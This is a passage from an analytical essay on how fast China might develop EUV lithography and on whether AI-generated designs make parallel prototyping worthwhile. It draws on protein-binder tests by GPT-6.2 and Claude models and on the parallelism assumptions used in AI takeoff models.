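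Good yields of 7-nanometre chips from these machines within the next few years would contradict the forecast. Two summaries of the same Financial Times article differ on what has been made so far, and neither gives a yield. Techzine's *Huawei leads China's development of an ASML alternative* reports that SMIC is already using Yuliangsheng's machine to make 7-nanometre-class chips by exposing each layer several times, while TrendForce's summary describes tests on less complex chips.

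The bank UBS is more optimistic about immersion lithography than the AI Futures Project. UBS thinks China could produce immersion machines in volume between about 2028 and 2031, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). The two forecasts are compatible, because a company can make many 28-nanometre machines several years before its customers can use them profitably at 7 nanometres.

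### When EUV might produce chips

Reuters' sources said that the government wants working chips from the Shenzhen prototype by 2028, and that people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. These dates are for an easier achievement than the one the AI Futures Project places in the late 2030s. One of ASML's alpha demo tools helped make a working device in 2008, but products followed 11 years later. If the Shenzhen team makes its first working chip in 2028 and then progresses at ASML's pace, its machines will produce chips for sale in 2039.

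UBS doubts that China will develop EUV machines within the next decade. Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* quotes a UBS analyst who wrote that Chinese toolmakers "seem to be at a similar stage to ASML in 2004". ASML shipped its first immersion machine that year, so the comparison fits what China has reportedly achieved with immersion. ASML's first EUV products came 15 years later, and the same interval would put China's in 2041. The AI Futures Project places the Shenzhen prototype at the stage ASML had reached between 2006 and 2008.

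*China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that Korean specialists also doubt China can develop a viable EUV machine within ten years. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV researcher at Hanyang University, pointed out that a Korean company had also built an EUV source and used it to print a pattern, and that this meant little for commercial chipmaking. He thinks China may publicise its prototypes partly to persuade other countries that export controls are pointless.

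*Innovation under Pressure* is more open to the possibility that China will have a working production machine before 2030. Its most optimistic scenario relies on unverified reports that SiCarrier received the prototype about a year ago and is already building a complete production process around it. But the article lists other things the process would need, including suitable resists, nearly flawless mask blanks and machines for writing masks. No Chinese company is known to make mask writers as good as the leading Austrian and Japanese ones. Separate teams can work on all of these at once, but chipmakers will have to wait until all of them are ready.

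### Following a known solution

If China develops extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography faster than ASML did, the main reason may be that its engineers already know the method works, rather than parallel funding. The chip industry spent years comparing EUV with X-rays and electron beams, and then xenon with tin as the material for generating EUV light. The AI Futures Project notes that Chinese developers can skip such comparisons because research papers describe what succeeded.

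China has also acquired practical experience. Signing bonuses for foreign-trained chip experts started at 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000), according to government documents that Reuters reviewed. Reuters' sources said copying ASML's machines would have been nearly impossible without the company's former engineers. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components from DUV and EUV machines, while a camera at each desk records their work.

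An engineer who has worked on several generations of ASML machines remembers many of the faults found in each one, which is knowledge that parallel prototyping cannot provide. A follower that hires such an engineer can therefore skip some rounds of building and testing.

This knowledge also makes extra prototypes less valuable, as a change to Nelson's aircraft example shows. When each design had a 40% chance of being good, a second prototype saved 7.2 months and reduced the total cost. If copying a successful aircraft raised that chance to 90%, the average time with one prototype would fall by 15 months, from 58 to 43, and the cost would fall from $90 million to $65 million. A second prototype would then save only another 2.7 months and add $5.5 million to the cost.

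Mansfield's survey is a rough guide to how much time companies save by using outside technology: about 25% for Japanese firms and almost nothing for American ones. The AI Futures Project's comparison with ASML's machines implies that China will take 12 to 14 years to get from its 2025 prototype to commercial EUV, arriving between 2037 and 2039. A 25% saving would shorten that to between 9 and 10.5 years, or 2034 to 2036. China might save more time than Mansfield's firms because it has hired so many of ASML's engineers, or less because most of those firms could buy the parts they needed.

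A follower may also be unable to use the known solution. A Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times suggests that Lin's team chose a solid-state laser partly because China already has a strong industry making them, and partly to avoid patents on carbon dioxide laser systems. Lin's team therefore faces some of the uncertainty that a pioneer faces, and it makes sense for China to fund other light sources too.

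A company can know what a part must do and still be unable to make it. Everyone in the industry knows that an EUV machine needs extremely smooth mirrors, but only Zeiss makes them for production machines. According to Reuters' sources, the difficulty of obtaining such optics is a main reason the Shenzhen prototype lags behind ASML's machines. If a Chinese mirror team has a 40% chance of success, adding an independent team with the same odds raises the chance that at least one succeeds by 24 percentage points. If a light source that follows ASML's design has a 90% chance, adding a second on the same terms raises it by only nine points. Reuters names only the Changchun institute as working on the prototype's optics, while at least four teams are developing light sources. Other mirror teams may be working in secret, but if Changchun has no rival, a second mirror team would probably save more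 time than a fifth light source.

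## Whether AI-generated designs make more prototypes worth building

Every parallel branch requires paying engineers to design it, workshops and suppliers to build it, and a crew to test it. An AI model that produces designs directly lowers only the design cost; polishing a mirror, for example, takes just as long whether an engineer or a model designed it.

Suppose a working machine would be worth $10 billion to a toolmaker, and each branch has a 10% chance of producing one. Design costs $100 million a branch, and building and testing cost another $100 million. Scherer's rule for when another branch is worth its cost gives these results:

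| Who designs the branches | Cost per branch | Chance per branch | Branches worth building | Total cost | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | $200 million | 10% | 16 | $3.2 billion | 81% |
| AI, at no cost | $100 million | 10% | 22 | $2.2 billion | 90% |
| AI, at no cost and with better designs | $100 million | 30% | 10 | $1.0 billion | 97% |

If designs are free, the 22nd branch adds $109 million in expected benefit and costs $100 million, while the 23rd would add only $98 million for the same cost. If AI also triples each design's chance of success, ten branches are almost certain to include a working one, so an 11th would add very little. Making designs cheaper therefore increases the number of prototypes worth building, but making them more likely to work can reduce it.

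Better designs make more prototypes worth building only if each prototype's chance of success was very low to begin with. If a prototype costs $100 million and has a 1% chance of success, none is worth building. If the chance rises to 3%, the toolmaker should build 37.

Free designs matter less when the hardware is expensive. If building and testing a branch costs $400 million, about the price of a high-NA machine, and designing it would otherwise cost $100 million, free design raises the number of branches worth building only from seven to nine.

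Better designs could raise a toolmaker's profit from testing prototypes in parallel. In Scherer's 2011 calculations, a company that ran all its experiments at once could keep 32% of the largest possible benefit as profit when each experiment had a 1% chance of success, and 93% when each had a 20% chance.

Fast design also helps serial iteration more than parallel prototyping. Suppose a two-year round consists of eight months of design and 16 months of building and testing. If AI makes design instantaneous, a team that builds five prototypes at once finishes eight months sooner, while a team that builds five in turn saves eight months in every round and finishes 40 months sooner.

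### Proteins that AI designed and laboratories tested

The largest recent tests of AI-generated designs involve proteins. A binder is a protein that attaches to a chosen target, such as a molecule involved in a disease. Laboratories can make and test hundreds of binders, so the results show what share of designs work:

| Designs | Number tested | Number that bound | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New small binders from GPT-6.2, for five targets | 322 | 35 | 11% |
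| New versions of the binding loops of six nanobodies (small antibodies) | 182 | 128 | 70% |
| Redesigned fragments of five antibody drugs | 272 | 179 | 66% |
| New small binders from two Claude models, for 15 targets | 1,320 | 354 | 27% |

The first three results are from OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, and the counts are from 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). GPT-6.2, a general-purpose model, designed the shapes of the new binders. Specialised programs then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. 凤凰网 compares the 11% with the 19% reported in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program.

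The model did far better when it altered proteins that already worked. At a 70% success rate, two independent designs have a 91% chance of including at least one binder, whereas at 11% a laboratory would need about 20 for a similar chance. A toolmaker that uses AI to modify a proven wafer stage should therefore need fewer prototypes than one that uses it to design a new kind of stage.

*Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) reports the last result. Anthropic gave its models Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview a list of targets, a computing budget and a long set of instructions. In campaigns of 24 or 48 hours, the models chose where on each target to bind, ran open-source design programs and returned 30 ranked designs per target. People placed orders for the designs without changing them. Another 120 designs gave no usable result because their target clumped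 during the test.

These experiments support the idea that better designs need fewer tests. According to Shanehsazzadeh, early design campaigns tested between 10,000 and 100,000 designs to find binders, while recent methods need only tens or hundreds. In an open competition to bind a protein called RBX1, 9 of 245 newly invented designs worked. Of Claude's 90 designs, 28 worked. If designs succeeded independently, a laboratory would need to test 62 designs at the competition's success rate for a 90% chance of at least one binder, but only seven at Claude's. The comparison somewhat favors Claude because its reading list included results from the competition.

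Binding to a target is also a low standard. Only 42 of the 1,320 designs (3%) bound very tightly, with a dissociation constant below one nanomolar, and a drug has to do much more than bind. Similarly, a lithography prototype might produce an image but be far too slow for a chip factory.

### Screening designs before building them

Once designs are cheap to produce, a company can generate thousands, rank them by computer and build only the most promising. Suppose 10 of every 100 designs are good, and a simulation passes 80% of the good designs and 20% of the bad ones. Eight good designs and 18 bad ones would remain, so a design that passes would have a 31% chance of being good, up from 10%.

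This is almost the same improvement as in the third row of the toolmaker's table. Screening can therefore pick better designs out of a batch of cheap ones, and with that improvement the toolmaker should build about ten prototypes instead of 22. It would have to generate about 40 designs to find ten that pass.

Scherer's dartboard experiment shows the same effect in an extreme form. When each dart costs $4,000, a player throwing at random should throw at least 100 darts, but a player with perfect aim should stop after an average of 29, having hit every payoff worth more than a dart.

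In the Claude campaigns, screening worked fairly well within each target. Across 41 ranked lists, 49% of the top-ranked designs bound, compared with 28% of all the designs on the lists. Screening was much worse at predicting which targets would yield few binders. The three least successful targets had median scores of 0.68 to 0.70, while two successful ones had 0.72. Those scores gave little reason to expect that 72 of 90 designs would bind one target and none of 90 would bind another.

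A simulation can reject a design only for faults it models. If a simulation of a light source leaves out hot hydrogen and tin on the chamber walls, the designs it passes are as likely to suffer from them as designs picked at random.

Even an imperfect ranking weakens the case for building every design at once. Scherer showed in 1966 that when some approaches are more promising than others, a serial team should start with the most promising one, so a parallel team saves less time. Suppose three designs have chances of success of 50%, 30% and 10%. A serial team that tries them in that order needs 1.85 rounds on average. If each design had about a 32% chance instead, the overall chance of success would be the same, but the team would need 2.14 rounds on average. Building all three at once therefore saves 0.85 rounds when the team can rank the designs this way, compared with 1.14 when their chances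 are equal.

### Designs that share the same mistakes

The toolmaker's table assumes that branches fail independently. Designs from one AI model may not fail independently, because the model could make the same error about a material or a physical effect in all of them.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that such an error ruins every design from the model. If each design still has a 10% chance of working overall, the toolmaker should build 15 prototypes instead of 22, and the chance that at least one works falls from 90% to 63%. More prototypes from the same model could never raise it above 70%. If eight of the 15 designs came from one model and seven from another, and the two models' errors were independent, the chance would be 73%.

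In the protein results, designs on the same list strongly tended to fail together. Across the 41 lists, 44% of the designs ranked in the top five bound. If designs had succeeded independently, about 94% of the lists would have had at least one binder in the top five, but according to Shanehsazzadeh, only 27 of the 41 (66%) did. Testing all 30 designs on each list found a binder on 36 lists.

Some targets are harder than others, so not all of these shared failures were the models' mistakes. But a company with only one target, such as a toolmaker trying to build one kind of machine, cannot make up for failure there by succeeding at something easier.

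The instructions to Claude were meant to force variety. The models had to use seven different programs to generate shapes, and no program could supply more than half of the final designs for a target. Later stages were much more uniform. One program, SolubleMPNN, generated the sequences for 86% of the designs for which Shanehsazzadeh lists the tools, and the official ranking formula used the same three prediction programs throughout. An error in any of these programs could affect designs that looked very different at the start.

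Changing the model sometimes helped. None of Mythos Preview's 60 designs for the target TNFα were binders, but several of Opus 4.8's were. For another target, latent GDF-8, none of Opus 4.8's 30 designs succeeded, but 14 of Mythos Preview's 30 did. Both results are what we would expect if the models made different mistakes, though these are only two targets and the differences may be due to luck.

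If a toolmaker asked one model for 20 light sources that use tin droplets, the designs would differ in their nozzles and laser pulses, but all 20 would have to keep tin off the mirrors. A free-electron laser would avoid that problem. Useful diversity therefore comes from different physical principles, and also from different training data, simulation programs and suppliers. A toolmaker can check for it by listing what would make each design fail and counting the designs that share no cause of failure.

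### How closely a protein test resembles a machine test

Anthropic's single-target campaigns had a computing budget of $10,000 for 30 protein designs, or at most $333 a design. Both laboratories that tested the proteins could handle more than a thousand designs. In its main test, one of them exposed each design to its target at five concentrations, for five minutes each. A lithography machine, by contrast, can cost more than a million times as much as one of these designs, and engineers may need months to learn whether it works reliably.

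A wrong measurement also matters more when there are fewer prototypes. The two protein laboratories agreed on 89% of the designs they both measured. A few errors hardly change the result across more than a thousand designs, but a toolmaker with five prototypes might choose the wrong one because of a single bad reading.

*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts biomedical research with mathematics, where computers can check many candidate solutions at almost no cost. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive and gives only partial information. These problems are much more severe for a complete lithography machine than for a protein.

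Some parts of an EUV lithography machine are more like proteins, in that many candidates can be tested at once. Chemists can make many resists and expose small patches of each, and engineers can put samples of different mirror coatings under EUV light at the same time. AI-generated candidates could make many more of these tests worthwhile. Droplet generators and wafer stages are more expensive to build, and free designs add the fewest parallel prototypes for the complete machine.

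### A growing queue of untested ideas

Scientists already report having more ideas than they can test. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said that over the past two years their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection.

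Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the survey recruited scientists through online panels, so it may have included too many frequent AI users. The figures are also opinions about what changed, not counts of experiments. Still, they fit what we would expect at a company that lowers the cost of designing without adding capacity to test.

Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, reports that almost a third of scientists in physical sciences and engineering named physical experiments or data collection as their main constraint. The scientists saved nearly seven hours a week with AI, but nearly half of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking the output. Gamble explains that checking an AI prediction in physical fields often means doing the experiment.

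A longer queue is valuable only if its ideas are good. Codreanu told Gamble that the study had not examined the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspected many were worth considering. About half of the scientists said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work. If engineers respond to AI in the same way, a long list of candidates could be mostly minor variations on existing machines, probably with the same weaknesses.

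*Conjecture Machines*, a July 2026 essay from Google DeepMind, says the biggest question for policymakers and science funders is how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas. In *Science at the Frontier*, OpenAI researchers Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) raise a similar concern, warning that faster work on some tasks may have little effect if other essential tasks remain bottlenecks. Still, 98% of the scientists who answered their survey expected AI to speed up discovery in their field.

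When test capacity is fixed, being able to generate designs cheaply mainly helps a company choose better ones to test. If each design had a 10% chance of being good, a facility that could test 12 a year would find 1.2 good ones on average, or 3.7 with the screen described earlier. The company would have to generate about 46 designs a year for 12 to pass the screen. Generating more would help only if a better screen could pick out stronger candidates among them.

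### How models of AI takeoff treat parallel effort

Forecasters face the same question when they model AI takeoff, a period in which AI systems do much of the research that improves AI. They need to estimate how much faster research goes when many more researchers, human or artificial, work at the same time. A common approach comes from the economics of growth:

rate of progress = c × R^λ

R is the amount of research effort at one time, c is a constant, and λ (lambda) measures how well the effort can run in parallel. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed. If it is less than 1, researchers partly duplicate each other's work, which economists call "stepping on toes". The formula gives these speeds:

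| λ | Speed with twice the effort | Speed with ten times the effort | Effort needed for ten times the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 10 times | 10 times |
| 0.7 | 1.6 times | 5 times | 27 times |
| 0.4 | 1.3 times | 2.5 times | 316 times |

The economist Charles Jones put such an exponent into an influential growth model in 1995. Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model for the funder Open Philanthropy uses a central value of 0.7 for the exponent.

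The exponent can be converted into the time-cost elasticity that economists have measured for development projects. With λ at 0.7, a project with twice the staff finishes in 62% of the time. It spends twice as much a month, so its total cost rises by 23%. In general,

time-cost elasticity = (1 − λ) ÷ λ

An exponent λ of 0.7 therefore corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.43. Mansfield's average elasticity of 1.75 corresponds to a λ of only 0.36, and the 4.3 reported for electrical products and instruments corresponds to 0.19. Ten times the effort would make development 2.3 times as fast at Mansfield's average and 1.5 times as fast at the figure for electrical products and instruments, compared with five times as fast in a model that uses 0.7.

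The takeoff models could still be right despite this gap, because a research field contains many separate questions that different teams can pursue, while the steps in developing one machine often depend on each other. Mansfield's figures also come from managers' estimates. But applying the exponent from a takeoff model to a lithography machine would probably overestimate how much parallel work can speed up its development.

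Returns can also fall faster than a constant exponent implies. In Scherer's example of ten branches with a 20% chance each, trying two at a time instead of one makes the search 1.8 times as fast, which corresponds to a λ of 0.85. Going from five at a time to ten makes it only 1.3 times as fast, for a λ of 0.41. The formula also has no minimum duration, so it implies that with enough researchers, the Air Force in Nelson's example could finish its aircraft in a week, even though the prototype and later development take at least 40 months.

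A thousand copies of an AI engineer would count as more parallel effort, so the exponent would reduce their contribution to account for duplicated work. An AI engineer that thinks a thousand times faster would avoid much of that duplication, because each idea could build on the last. Neither could get the results of a 500-hour test any sooner, unless it found a shorter test to use instead.

### Whether AI could build and test the prototypes too

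AI would ease all these limits if it also lowered the cost of construction and testing. In the first example, 22 branches were worth building at $100 million each when designs were free and had a 10% chance of success. If robots and automated test stands cut the cost of each branch to $10 million, the number worth building would double to 44, and the chance that at least one worked would rise to 99%. Cheaper hardware would add many more branches than free design did, but only if the branches failed independently.

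Existing automated labs are a long way from that. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who has built virtual labs run by AI, told Hall that automated labs can do only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry. They can also be prohibitively expensive. In lithography, the focus on chemistry favours work on resists, because these labs already mix and test chemicals.

Robots and AI are improving quickly, so today's laboratories are a poor guide to what will be possible in ten years. A more lasting objection is that automation would have to reach the whole supply chain. If robots could assemble a lithography machine in a week but its mirrors took a year to make, the company would still wait a year. Someone would have to automate mirror production too, and the first automated mirror factory would need several rounds of building and testing.

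Simulation might also replace many physical tests, so that engineers would need fewer machines and could examine a design in hours instead of months. Hall reports, however, that larger and more complex experiments need more complex models, and that data to train these are hard to find. EUV developers at a 2023 NIST meeting identified a similar problem, as nobody had reliable data on molten tin at the pressures they used. Physical tests that fill such gaps would make later simulations more accurate, so a company might have to run more tests at first to reduce the number it needs later.

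*AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) makes a more modest argument that applies even if physical experiments remain slow: AI can improve the design of the next experiment by comparing past results with competing explanations on a scale no individual could match. It can also propose experiments that would distinguish between those explanations.

By diagnosing faults better, AI could help a toolmaker learn more from each prototype. If a project needs five rounds of two years each and better diagnosis reduces this to three, the company saves four years without paying for extra prototypes. The gain depends on having measured the right things. At the Circored plant, for example, nobody had anticipated most of the faults, and an AI system could have found their causes only if the plant's instruments had recorded useful evidence. A toolmaker that expects to rely on AI for diagnosis may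 therefore gain more from putting extra sensors in its next prototype than from building a second copy.
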